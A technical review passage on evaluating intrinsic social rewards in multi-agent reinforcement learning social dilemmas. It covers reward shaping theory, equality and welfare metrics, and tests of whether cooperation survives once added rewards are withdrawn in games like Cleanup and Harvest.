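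*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the argument to games. If the other players' policies stay fixed, potential-based shaping shifts all of one player's returns by the same constant, so that player's best replies do not change. This holds for each player separately, so the Nash equilibria stay the same however many players receive such a reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved a converse. For an added reward of any other form, there may be a game in which it creates an equilibrium that the original lacked, but it need not do so in every game. For example, counting the partner's reward equally is not potential-based, and it left both equilibria of the Stag Hunt in place.

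Devlin and Kudenko also showed how much a potential can influence learning. In their game, one agent's first move takes a pair either to a safe branch worth 9 or to a state where both must pick the same action. They gain 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. Pairs learned to match in 72 per cent of cases without shaping, in all cases with a potential that favoured matching, and in none with a potential that favoured a mismatch. The pairs that never learned to match settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Devlin and Kudenko then tried an added reward that was not potential-based. It gave 10 for entering the matching state and 30 for a mismatch, which brought the total reward to 30 for a mismatch and 20 for a match, compared with 9 for the safe branch. The agents learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game and loses 10 points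 there every time.

Social rewards generally lack the potential form because their totals depend on what the agents do. An agent with a prosocial reward gains more over an episode if its partner eats more, and no later reward cancels that gain. Guilt penalties likewise accumulate while the agent is ahead. In a social dilemma, the designer usually wants this dependence. For example, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one starting state, so a potential would add the same constant to all four outcomes and the players would still defect.

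A designer could still use a social quantity as a potential. If the potential were minus the current guilt penalty, the agent would lose reward as its lead grew and regain it as the lead shrank. This could steer early learning towards fairness, but it would not make a fair outcome stable if it was not already. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method for converting any added reward into potential-based form. It also describes PIES, which gradually lowers the weight of the added reward to zero during training. If PIES were used to withdraw a social reward, whether cooperation lasted afterwards would again depend on the game's own equilibria.

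### Games too large for a payoff table

For Cleanup and Harvest, the nearest equivalent to these calculations is a Schelling diagram that plots extrinsic reward. If the cooperation curve is higher than the defection curve at the right-hand end, no member of a fully cooperative group gains by switching to the defecting policy. SocialJax's open version of Harvest passes this check, but its version of Cleanup does not. The Cleanup curves may still cross further left, where some agents clean and the rest eat, so a designer has to decide how many cleaners count as cooperation before testing whether it is stable.

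The diagram compares only two policies, but agents can learn others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that goes on indefinitely, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gains 1 point immediately and loses 3 in the next round. If the discount factor is above 1/3, defecting lowers the player's total discounted reward, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium on extrinsic reward alone. Two unconditional cooperators are not, even though both pairs produce the same record of unbroken cooperation. If the players know which round is last, even the tit-for-tat equilibrium fails, as Willis and colleagues point out, because defecting in that round cannot be punished, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

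After training, a designer can check the agents' policies by freezing all but one and training that one further on extrinsic reward. Garrido-Merchán explains that ordinary single-agent methods are sound here because the other agents' policies are fixed. If the agent finds a policy that gets more extrinsic reward, the group was not in equilibrium. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of equilibrium, because the agent may not have explored enough.

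Weights worked out from a payoff table do not carry over to these games. With smoothed rewards, an agent that gets one apple ahead of everyone is penalized at every step until that lead fades. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, the penalties add up to about ten times the guilt weight $\beta$, so a weight of 0.05 has about the same effect as a weight of 0.5 in a single-round game.

An added reward can change the payoffs and still work mainly for another reason. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion also gives agents early warning of harm that would otherwise affect their own rewards much later. When they delivered the penalties late, the benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. A late penalty still reduces the total reward for selfish behaviour, so altered payoffs alone are unlikely to explain the cooperation they saw. In Harvest, where restraint may already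 be an equilibrium, early warning could be all that the learners lacked. In Cleanup, it could teach agents that cleaning produces apples, but an agent that has learned this can still get more reward by leaving the cleaning to others.

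## Score the agents on the game's own reward

After training, the easiest test is to let the agents play and count only the game's own reward, which in Cleanup and Harvest is apples minus fines. Hughes and colleagues report several measures because, they argue, a single number can't describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. A useful log has five entries: the reward each agent trained on, its individual return, the group's collective return, a measure of equality, and the reward each agent would get if it switched to defecting.

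### What the totals and averages leave out

Suppose five agents play Cleanup. Two clean the river and earn 10 each, and the other three harvest and earn 90 each. The numbers are invented, but the division of labour is realistic. When Hughes and colleagues trained groups with a guilt penalty, two agents in each group consistently did a large share of the cleaning.

If these agents had trained on a prosocial reward that weighs everyone equally, each agent's training reward would be the group average of 58. The training log would show five equally successful agents, and only a separate count of apples would show that two of them earned only 10 each. With a guilt penalty, training reward can rise while return falls, because an agent that stops eating loses apples but also avoids the penalty. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that inequity-averse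 agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating and harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. The training reward is still worth logging, because if it rises while returns stay flat, the agents have learned little beyond satisfying the added term.

The group's collective return is 290. The usual equality score is

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N\,C}\sum_{i<j}\left|R_i - R_j\right|,$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s individual return, $C$ is the collective return and $N$ is the number of agents. The sum counts each pair of agents once. The term after the minus sign is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. In the example, six pairs consist of a cleaner and a harvester, and the two returns in each pair differ by 80, so the sum is 480. The denominator is 5 × 290 = 1,450, so equality is 1 − 0.33, or about 0.67.

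Some researchers put $N-1$ in place of $N$ in the denominator, which lowers the example's score to 0.59. The difference is largest in very unequal groups. If one of five agents takes everything, the score is 0.2 with $N$ and 0 with $N-1$. Equality scores from papers that use different versions are not comparable. Both versions also stop giving meaningful scores when fines make returns negative, because the total in the denominator can then be close to zero or negative.

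Researchers sometimes want one number that covers both output and fairness. Jaques and colleagues multiply collective return by equality. Mohamed and colleagues use a form of Nash welfare, which is based on the geometric mean of the returns:

$$W = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\big(1+\max(R_i,0)\big)\right) - 1.$$

These measures can rank the same groups very differently.

| Returns of the five agents | Collective return | Equality | Return × equality | Nash welfare |
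|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 | 290 | 0.67 | 194 | 38 |
| 58 each | 290 | 1 | 290 | 58 |
| 39 each | 195 | 1 | 195 | 39 |
| 1,000, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 3 |

Multiplying by equality ranks the group with a monopolist slightly above the group in which everyone earns 39. Nash welfare ranks it far below, but doesn't show that the monopolist's group produced five times as many apples. Reporting the five individual returns takes little more space than reporting any of these summaries, and readers can calculate every summary from the returns.

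The period over which the log averages returns also matters, because agents might take turns at the job that lowers their own reward. Mohamed and colleagues test this in Escape Room, a game in which at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that agents at the door can leave and collect 10 each. The best possible total is 17 per episode, whether the same three agents always pull the lever or all five rotate. Distinguishing these cases requires averaging each agent's return over many episodes. The groups that learned to escape kept fixed roles, so two agents earned 10 each and three lost 1 each. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a running record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, one kind of inequity-averse group shared the lever work. Its total fell to about 13, but its lowest earner averaged 1.3.

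### What an agent would earn by defecting

A collective return of 290 and an equality of 0.67 do not show whether the two cleaners have any reason to keep cleaning. Suppose one cleaner is enough to keep some apples growing. If the other moves to the field, the harvest drops from 290 apples to 170. The remaining cleaner still gets 10 and the four agents in the field get 40 each, so the agent that moved has quadrupled its return. In a group like this, both cleaners will keep cleaning only as long as they have some incentive other than apples.

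Suppose instead that apples grow only if at least two agents clean. A cleaner that leaves the river ends up with almost nothing, so it does better to stay and earn 10. The returns before the switch are the same in both cases, but the game's own payoffs give the cleaners a reason to stay only in the second.

Equal rewards also don't show whether cooperation will survive without the added social rewards. If five agents take turns cleaning and earn 58 each, one that skips its turn may earn more than 58 by eating while the others clean in its place.

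To measure the gain from defecting, a tester can freeze four of the agents, replace the fifth with a policy that only harvests, and average that policy's extrinsic return over many episodes. The tester has to repeat this for each of the five places, because agents in different roles have different alternatives. The harvesting policy can come from an unshaped group, but retraining the fifth agent on extrinsic reward, as in the equilibrium check described earlier, may find a way to defect that earns a higher return. The Schelling diagrams of Hughes and colleagues also plot the whole group's average return if one player defects, so readers can compare the group's loss with the individual's gain.

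In some games the collective return rises when one agent exploits another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives measured payoffs for a two-agent version of Harvest with a beam that stuns its target. Each agent earns about 0.3 per step when both hold back, and 0.06 when both strip the apples. A lone defector earns 0.9 by stunning its partner and taking the apples, while the partner earns −0.01. The total is therefore about 0.6 under mutual cooperation and 0.89 under exploitation, so ranking the pairs by collective return would put the exploiting pair first. These payoffs also fail one of the conditions for a social dilemma given earlier, that two cooperators together earn more than a defector and its victim.

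Individual returns can also affect whether a social preference could survive competition. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019), who let evolution set the weights of agents' intrinsic rewards. Altruistic rewards did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own returns, but they could evolve when group members' fitness was linked.

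### The social influence experiments

The social influence reward makes a good test case because a group could earn plenty of it but little of the game's own (extrinsic) reward. Jaques and colleagues scored every group on its total extrinsic reward.

The researchers trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with A3C. For each version of the reward, they tried random settings and reported the best one, using five seeds (separate training runs from different random starting points). They also gradually raised the weight of the influence reward during training.

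| Collective return | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C without an added reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through communication | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions scored higher than plain A3C in both games. Compared with inequity aversion, basic influence and communication scored higher in Harvest and lower in Cleanup, while the version with a model of other agents did the reverse. The inequity aversion scores come from the earlier study by Hughes and colleagues, so differences in tuning or network design may explain part of the gap.

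A fairer comparison is with the control agents that Jaques and colleagues built for each version. These agents had the same additions, such as a view of others' actions or a channel for messages, but no influence reward. Seeing others' actions and learning to predict them each helped without the reward, and adding the reward helped further. The advantage over the controls also held when Jaques and colleagues averaged results from the five best settings instead of reporting only the best.

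In the basic influence version, influencers choose their actions first, and the other agents see those actions before choosing their own. The best Harvest setting had three influencers and two agents that learned from the game's own reward alone. This comes close to testing influencers with partners that receive no social reward, but we can't tell from a group total whether the influencers or their partners earned more. The best Cleanup setting had a single influencer but also gave the influence reward to the agents it influenced, so its score of 190 does not show what one influencer can achieve among ordinary selfish learners.

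Jaques and colleagues examined one Cleanup group in detail. Its influencer moved only when going after an apple and otherwise stood still. Other agents, which could not see the whole field, learned to treat its movement as a sign that apples had grown. In one episode, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer from the influencer's behaviour that no apples had appeared yet. This signal was useful to the group, but by this account the influencer spent its time collecting apples or waiting for them while another agent cleaned. The added reward had made the influencer informative without making it give up reward for others.

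**Influence through communication.** Each agent also sends a symbol to the others at every step. The part of its network that chooses messages learns from the influence reward, and the part that chooses actions learns only from extrinsic reward. In the best Cleanup setting, the message part received no extrinsic reward.

Jaques and colleagues argue that this arrangement makes harmful influence unlikely. A listener can ignore messages, and since its actions are trained only on the reward from apples, it should learn to respond only to messages that help it collect more. Influence was indeed rare, exceeding its average on fewer than 10 per cent of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were influenced more often tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations are only suggestive, because a well-trained group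 might both communicate better and collect more apples. Jaques and colleagues add that their argument depends on repeated contact, because a speaker doesn't risk losing future influence by misleading a partner it will never meet again.

**Influence with a model of other agents.** In the third version, every agent can be an influencer. An agent gets the reward only for influencing agents it can see, because its predictions about them are more accurate. This version had the highest Cleanup score in the table, 392, and the lowest Harvest score of the three versions, 588.

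A further small experiment tested whether the influence reward could lead to helpful behaviour. One agent was shut in a box, and another could open it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps, compared with 0 per cent for agents trained without it. Opening the box sharply increased the influence reward because the freed agent could then behave differently. But with unlimited apples the helper gave up almost nothing, so the experiment does not involve a social dilemma. The formula could also reward an agent for shutting a free partner in, since that would change what the partner does.

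Jaques and colleagues warn that influence need not be cooperative. They add that the result may depend on the task and on the balance between the two rewards.

The scores in the table count only extrinsic reward, so the influence reward did not inflate them. They show that groups trained with the influence reward collected more apples than groups trained without it. They do not show whether the agents would keep cooperating if the influence reward stopped and learning continued, how they would do with partners from outside their group, or what each agent would have earned by defecting. In the communication version, the agents already chose their actions for extrinsic reward alone. If the influence reward stopped, their messages might change first, and cooperation might fail only because the messages had become unreliable.

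The closest work to an independent reproduction is Heemskerk's (2020) master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Heemskerk trained several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards, and found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the results. However, Heemskerk used PPO instead of A3C and did not tune the settings, and PPO failed completely in Harvest. The findings suggest that the benefit may depend on the learning method or on careful tuning, but they do not refute the original result. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a public code collection that Jaques helped to start and Heemskerk later extended, also shows results only for untuned PPO and describes A3C as untested.

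### High totals that leave some agents with nothing

Jaques and colleagues found that collective return could be misleading. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's score went up because the other four could harvest sustainably more easily. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done before them. They also multiplied collective return by equality, and the influence groups still scored higher.

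The other case involved a prosocial reward, in which Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. A multiple of 0.85 worked best in both games. These groups had high collective returns but very low equality. In Cleanup, every solution that scored above 20 in total left at least one agent with a return of zero or less. Such an agent had little incentive to change this, since another agent's apple raised its training reward almost as much as its own did.

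The same thing happens with only two agents. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) used a version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean fail. Pairs trained on the group's average reward collected a total of 0.18 apples per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs. But their equality was 0.06, compared with 0.34 for selfish pairs, using the version of the formula with $N-1$. Over 1,000 steps, these averages imply that the better-off agent's return rose from about 100 to 175 while its partner's fell from about 20 to 5. In all ten runs of each kind, one agent did the cleaning and the other relied on that cleaning.

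Wei and colleagues also apply the equality formula to the amount of cleaning each agent does. The score was zero for both the selfish pairs and the pairs trained on group reward. Inequity-averse pairs divided reward much more equally, scoring 0.60, but collected only 0.14 apples per step. Wei and colleagues attribute the higher equality of reward mainly to free riders leaving some apples for their partners, with little extra cleaning. A small harvest divided fairly can therefore look like cooperation in a log that records only equality.

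Mohamed and colleagues provide the most detailed recent record of individual returns. They trained five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. They chose settings on one set of seeds and reported results on eight others, which guards against picking a setting that was just lucky. Their prosocial agents added a multiple of the others' average smoothed reward to their own. The last row of the table shows inequity-averse agents that could not see one another's rewards, so each estimated the others' rewards from what it would have earned in their place. These agents also considered what others were about to earn, so they did not treat a cleaner as poor if it would soon have apples.

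| | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: lowest earner | Harvest: total | Harvest: lowest earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Prosocial | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Cleanup, the prosocial groups produced six times as much as selfish learners, but their two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the lowest earner got nothing. The inequity-averse groups with estimated rewards produced about 12 per cent less than the prosocial groups, but shared both the apples and the work almost evenly.

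In Harvest, the prosocial reward tripled the group's total but left most agents with fewer apples than selfish learners, who averaged 30 each. One agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and the other six got roughly 16 each. The inequity-averse groups that shared evenly in Cleanup also left one agent with almost nothing in Harvest, so a fair outcome in one game is little evidence of a fair outcome in the other. The large negative totals for agents that saw true rewards come from fines and varied enormously between runs.

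Timing measures help explain totals like these. Hughes and colleagues define sustainability as the average step at which agents collect their rewards. In the Harvest experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, selfish learners ate their apples at step 46 on average, and prosocial groups at step 195. The prosocial groups left apples to regrow, but one agent then collected most of the benefit.

The choice of measure can also determine which agents a researcher studies. When Mohamed and colleagues chose the best Cleanup setting by collective return, they got agents that saw one another's true rewards, whereas choosing by Nash welfare gave them agents that estimated those rewards. A study that tunes on collective return and then reports low equality may have selected for that inequality.

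In some training schemes, harvesters give part of their reward to the agents that clean. Kim and Sycara (2025) point out in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* that these cleaners may never receive any reward from the game itself. Earlier work measured fairness on game rewards and gifts combined, but Kim and Sycara count only the game's rewards. This is the right choice when gifts exist only during training, because the cleaners would lose them when training ends.

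High returns and equality can go together. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues plot the mean return of groups of language models against the Gini coefficient. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean return and one of the most even distributions in both the Cleanup-like and Harvest-like games. In the Cleanup-like game, the returns for gpt-6-sol were just as even but much lower.

Even a good score on both counts may not come from the social part of an added reward. Mohamed and colleagues included a control in Harvest that only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about the others. It reached a total of 302, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish learners. Its lowest earner got 31, more than in any group with a social preference, and it had the highest Nash welfare. Without that control, a researcher could easily have credited the same improvement to concern for others.

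## Remove the added reward and keep training

Counting apples shows how well a group does while it receives the added intrinsic reward. A tester has to remove that reward and let the agents keep learning to find out whether they would still cooperate when apples are their only reward.

### Running the test

The tester trains a group with the intrinsic reward until its behaviour settles, then saves the policies and the rest of the learning state, including each agent's estimates of future reward. Two copies of the group continue training from this saved state, one with extrinsic reward alone and the other, as a control, with the intrinsic reward still added. The tester regularly records each agent's return in both copies, along with a direct measure of cooperation, such as how much waste each agent cleans.

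The control matters because all the agents are still learning, so cooperation can lapse even if the reward stays in place. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of agents that could reward each other in Cleanup. Around episode 30,000, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while, although the rewards were still available. A tester who had removed the rewards just before then, and had no control, would have blamed the removal for the lapse.

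A third group should train for the same total time without ever receiving the intrinsic reward, because agents that still cooperate long after the reward is removed might have learned to do so by then without it. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020), agents in Harvest could give each other reward. Groups without this option reached the same final performance, but nearly 2,000 episodes later than the fastest group that had it.

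The tester can also remove the reward from only one agent to see whether that agent gains by no longer cooperating while the others still receive the reward. This test is closer to the mixed training in the next section.

Removing the added reward suddenly gives the test a clear starting point, but it can drastically change the size of the rewards, which may disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. Removing it gradually avoids this jump, but the test then starts only when the added reward's weight reaches zero, because until then the agents still have some of their old incentive.

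Some learning methods also reuse old experience. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) trained agents with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and learns from a store of past steps. Their store held 100,000 steps. If the stored steps include the added reward, the agents keep learning from it after the tester removes it from new steps, so the tester also has to empty the store or recalculate the rewards in it.

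The exploration rate, meaning how often agents try actions at random, needs the most care. If it is too low, an agent may never discover that defecting earns more reward, but too high a rate can destroy cooperation that would otherwise last. In the middle version of Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, two hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 6, so hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts more than 87.5 per cent of the time. Their agents began training with 30 per cent random actions. If a tester resumed training two committed hunters at that rate, each would hunt only 85 per cent of the time. Foraging would then be the better reply, and cooperation could collapse even though joint hunting is an equilibrium.

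### Frozen policies and reward inputs

Rewards affect a policy only through training updates, unless the policy receives reward information as input. Without that input, removing the intrinsic reward from a frozen policy does not change its behavior.

The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues are an exception because they observed everyone's smoothed rewards. Such an agent may have learned to clean when its own smoothed reward is higher than the others', and it could keep doing so after the guilt penalty is removed.

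Before removing the added reward, the tester can check whether an agent's cleaning depends on the figures that show how it compares with the others. This means running the frozen policies once with the true figures and once with false ones. If an agent cleans less when the figures show it level with the others than when they show it ahead, its cleaning depends on them. The false figures should not all be zero, because agents also see zeros at the start of an episode, when nobody has eaten and the river is dirty, and so might clean more. The tester should then remove the reward both with and without the true figures, to separate the effect of losing the information from the effect of losing the incentive.

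The same problem arises when agents give each other rewards. In one of Yang and colleagues' games, agents observe the total incentives that others have received so far in the episode. Lupu and Precup's agents, when they have a gift budget, observe how much of it is left. Removing these rewards would change the observations, so even a frozen policy might behave differently.

### What the payoffs predict

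Replicator dynamics gives a simple prediction of what happens after withdrawal. It describes a large population in which strategies that earn more than average spread. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, use it to study how households might learn to share cheap electricity. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, then

$$\dot x = x\,(\pi_C - \bar\pi) = x(1-x)(\pi_C - \pi_D),$$

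where $\dot x$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, $\pi_C$ and $\pi_D$ are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and $\bar\pi$ is the average payoff of everyone.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so the share of cooperators $x$ follows $\dot x = -x(1-x)$. The log odds of cooperation, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, therefore fall by 1 per unit of time. A population that starts at 99 per cent cooperation has log odds of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, so it reaches 50 per cent, where the log odds are zero, after about 4.6 time units.

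In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, −1, 3 and 2, hunting has an expected payoff $4x-3$ higher than foraging, where $x$ is the share of the population that hunts. Hunting is therefore the better choice only when more than three-quarters of the population hunts. A population with 99 per cent hunting stays there, while one with 70 per cent drifts towards foraging.

| Time since withdrawal | Prisoner's Dilemma, from 99% | Stag Hunt, from 99% | Stag Hunt, from 70% |
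|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| 2 | 93% | over 99% | 43% |
| 4 | 64% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 6 | 20% | over 99% | under 1% |

A time unit here depends on how fast the population learns, so it has no fixed length in episodes, and the shape of the decline is more informative than its duration. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is still at 93 per cent after two time units, because defection spreads from existing defectors and there are almost none yet. A tester who stopped there would probably report that cooperation had survived.

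Gradual removal can hide the decline for longer. Suppose the agents add their partner's reward, weighted by $w$, to their own, so that cooperating yields $3w-1$ more than defecting, and the tester lowers $w$ steadily from 0.5 to zero over ten time units. Cooperation rises slightly at first and starts to fall once $w$ drops below one third. When $w$ reaches zero, 89 per cent of the population still cooperates, and that share takes another 2.1 time units to fall to 50 per cent.

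Real learners can follow a different path under the same incentives. Yang and colleagues work out the exact learning update for an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting also pays 1 more. If $\theta$ is the probability that it cooperates, each update gives

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ the incentives that the partner pays for cooperating and defecting. The agent learns to cooperate if the first incentive exceeds the second by more than 1. With both at zero, its probability of cooperating falls by the same amount at every update. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that amount is 0.1, so a full cooperator would become a full defector in ten updates. There is no slow start because this agent adjusts its probability directly, whereas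 the replicator population changes most slowly when nearly everyone is doing the same thing.

### Reading a slow decline

Most deep reinforcement learners choose actions through a function that behaves more like the replicator population. An agent that cooperates 99.9 per cent of the time rarely defects, so it learns little about defecting and changes slowly. Its cooperation is then left over from earlier training.

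Poor exploration can have the same effect even in an agent that often acts at random. In Cleanup, a cleaner profits from defecting only after it leaves the river, crosses to the field and starts eating, so a single random step away from the river earns nothing. In Harvest, an agent can defect with one bite, so a withdrawal test there might show a decline in cooperation much sooner.

A real equilibrium should survive a disturbance. The tester can temporarily make the agents defect on a tenth of their moves, then see whether cooperation recovers. In the Stag Hunt above, a replicator population pushed down to 90 per cent hunting returns to 99 per cent in about 2.9 time units. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population at 90 per cent cooperation keeps falling and reaches 50 per cent in about 2.2 time units. Repeating the test from several levels of cooperation can also reveal a tipping point like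 the one at three quarters.

Cooperation may also decline and then level off. In SocialJax's version of Cleanup, which needs at least three cleaners, a group with four might lose one and keep the other three, because if another quit, the harvest would end for everyone, including the agent that quit. The tester should report the number of cleaners at which the group settles, not just whether cooperation survived.

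### Gifts between agents

The closest published experiments mostly involve rewards that agents give each other. These rewards can disappear without any action by the designer, because the agents may stop giving them.

Wang and colleagues let each agent in several two-action games give its partner 10 points from its own reward along with its usual move. They prove that this option leaves the equilibria of a one-shot game unchanged. Whatever the others do, an agent earns more by making the same move without the gift, so nobody gives in equilibrium. Gifts can still affect learning. An agent that hunts alone while its partner forages loses less if the partner happens to send a gift, and this can keep it hunting long enough for the pair to find the better equilibrium.

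The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended in the best equilibrium.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag Hunt, lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, lone hunter loses 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, lone hunter loses 6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, lone hunter loses 6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds, lone hunter loses 6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

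Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous and hurt slightly where it was least dangerous, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four in five of the riskier two-player runs failed to reach the joint hunt.

Wang and colleagues also plot a run in which the agents gave often at first, then gradually stopped and ended up hunting together. Cooperation therefore survived without the gifts, although the researchers did not remove the option to give and continue training. In the one-shot games, there is little reason to expect that removing it would change anything, since the agents had stopped using it and joint hunting was already an equilibrium. The effect is less certain in the ten-round game, where agents can base their next move on the last one. An agent there might hunt only if its partner keeps giving, in which case removing the gifts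 would stop it from hunting.

Lupu and Precup tested gifts in Harvest, with ten agents that could also tag each other with a beam. A tagged agent left the game for 25 steps. They compared three kinds of gift. In the first, the giver lost what it gave. In the other two, agents gave from a separate budget, without losing any of their own reward. The budget was 40 points per episode in one version and 1 point for every two apples eaten in the other. The designer added this reward to the game, but the agents decided who received it.

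Groups with either kind of budget did no better than groups without gifts. All of these groups depleted the apples between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 before recovering. Groups in which a gift reduced the giver's own reward largely avoided this depletion and performed best around episode 2,500. By the end of training, giving had almost stopped in every group, yet the harvest remained sustainable.

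However, the agents kept the apples growing by tagging one another, which reduced the number eating at any time, rather than by learning to harvest with restraint. Lupu and Precup suggest that gifts that took points from the giver helped mainly by teaching the agents to aim. Early in training, agents acting at random gave away points whenever others were in range, and tagging those others prevented the loss. Since the gifting and tagging beams had the same range, the agents were already good at tagging when overharvesting began.

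To separate restraint from tagging, the researchers reran saved policies with the gifting and tagging beams disabled and no further learning. With policies saved at the end of training, no kind of group harvested sustainably. This included groups trained without gifts, which had lost only tagging, so their failure helps to separate the effects of removing the two beams. Among policies saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, those trained with costly gifts harvested more sustainably than the rest. Lupu and Precup take this as a sign that gifts had encouraged some restraint, which faded as training went on.

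### Incentives that agents learn to pay

Yang and colleagues gave each agent a second network that sets how much the agent rewards the others for their actions. They trained this network by calculating how a reward would change the recipient's next policy update, and how that change would affect the giver's extrinsic return.

When one agent rewards another, the recipient trains on its extrinsic reward plus the reward it receives, but the giver's extrinsic reward does not go down. The giver's incentive network has a separate penalty for giving, which was set to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, in Cleanup, to one ten-thousandth of the reward given. Removing the added reward would therefore take away reward that was mostly created for the recipient rather than transferred from the giver.

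While the rewards were in place, two agents trained with this method nearly reached full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. These pairs collected far more apples than inequity-averse pairs and almost as many as a pair trained centrally on their joint reward.

Unlike the gifts, these incentives persisted. In Cleanup, the harvester was still rewarding the cleaner at the end of training. In a two-player version of Escape Room, where only one agent has to pull the lever, the agent at the lever continued to receive rewards, while the one at the door received almost none.

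The main experiments do not include a run in which the added rewards stop and learning continues, but the likely result in Escape Room is clear from the game's own rewards. The agent at the lever gets −1 from the game for pulling it and could get 0 by staying where it is. Without added rewards, it should learn to stay put, and the pair's total would fall from 9 to zero or below. In Cleanup, an agent might keep cleaning for longer, because it could learn that cleaning also produces apples for itself.

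Added rewards can also hide exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of Yang and colleagues' agents learned to defect while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating. Counting only extrinsic reward, the ordinary learner got the worst payoff in the game. If cooperation ended after the added reward was removed, the ordinary learner would be better off.

### When the game's payoffs change

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* changes the game's payoffs while keeping the incentives on. This changes how large the incentives are relative to the payoffs, but it does not test whether cooperation survives when the incentives are removed.

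One method in the comparison, called MATE, has agents reward each other with tokens of fixed value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice, and MATE's tokens were worth exactly 1. On one schedule, the game's payoffs grew steadily to five times their original size over 4,000 rounds of training. By the end, a token needed to be worth 5 but was still worth 1. Cooperation deteriorated, as expected if it had depended on the tokens.

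However, it also deteriorated on a schedule that shrank the payoffs to about 2 per cent of their original size, which made the tokens more than 50 times as large relative to the payoffs. A weaker incentive can't explain that result. Any large change in the balance of rewards may disrupt learning, which is another reason to compare sudden with gradual removal.

The paper's own method, DRIVE, scales its incentives to the payoffs. Agents compare rewards, and the one with the higher reward gives the difference to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating then earns 3 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. Across 20 runs per setting, cooperation held up on three of the four schedules. On the fourth, it dipped whenever the payoffs came close to zero, then recovered. The paper argues, without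 reporting an experiment, that mutual defection would again be possible if all the agents stopped exchanging reward information.

### Rewards created by the designer

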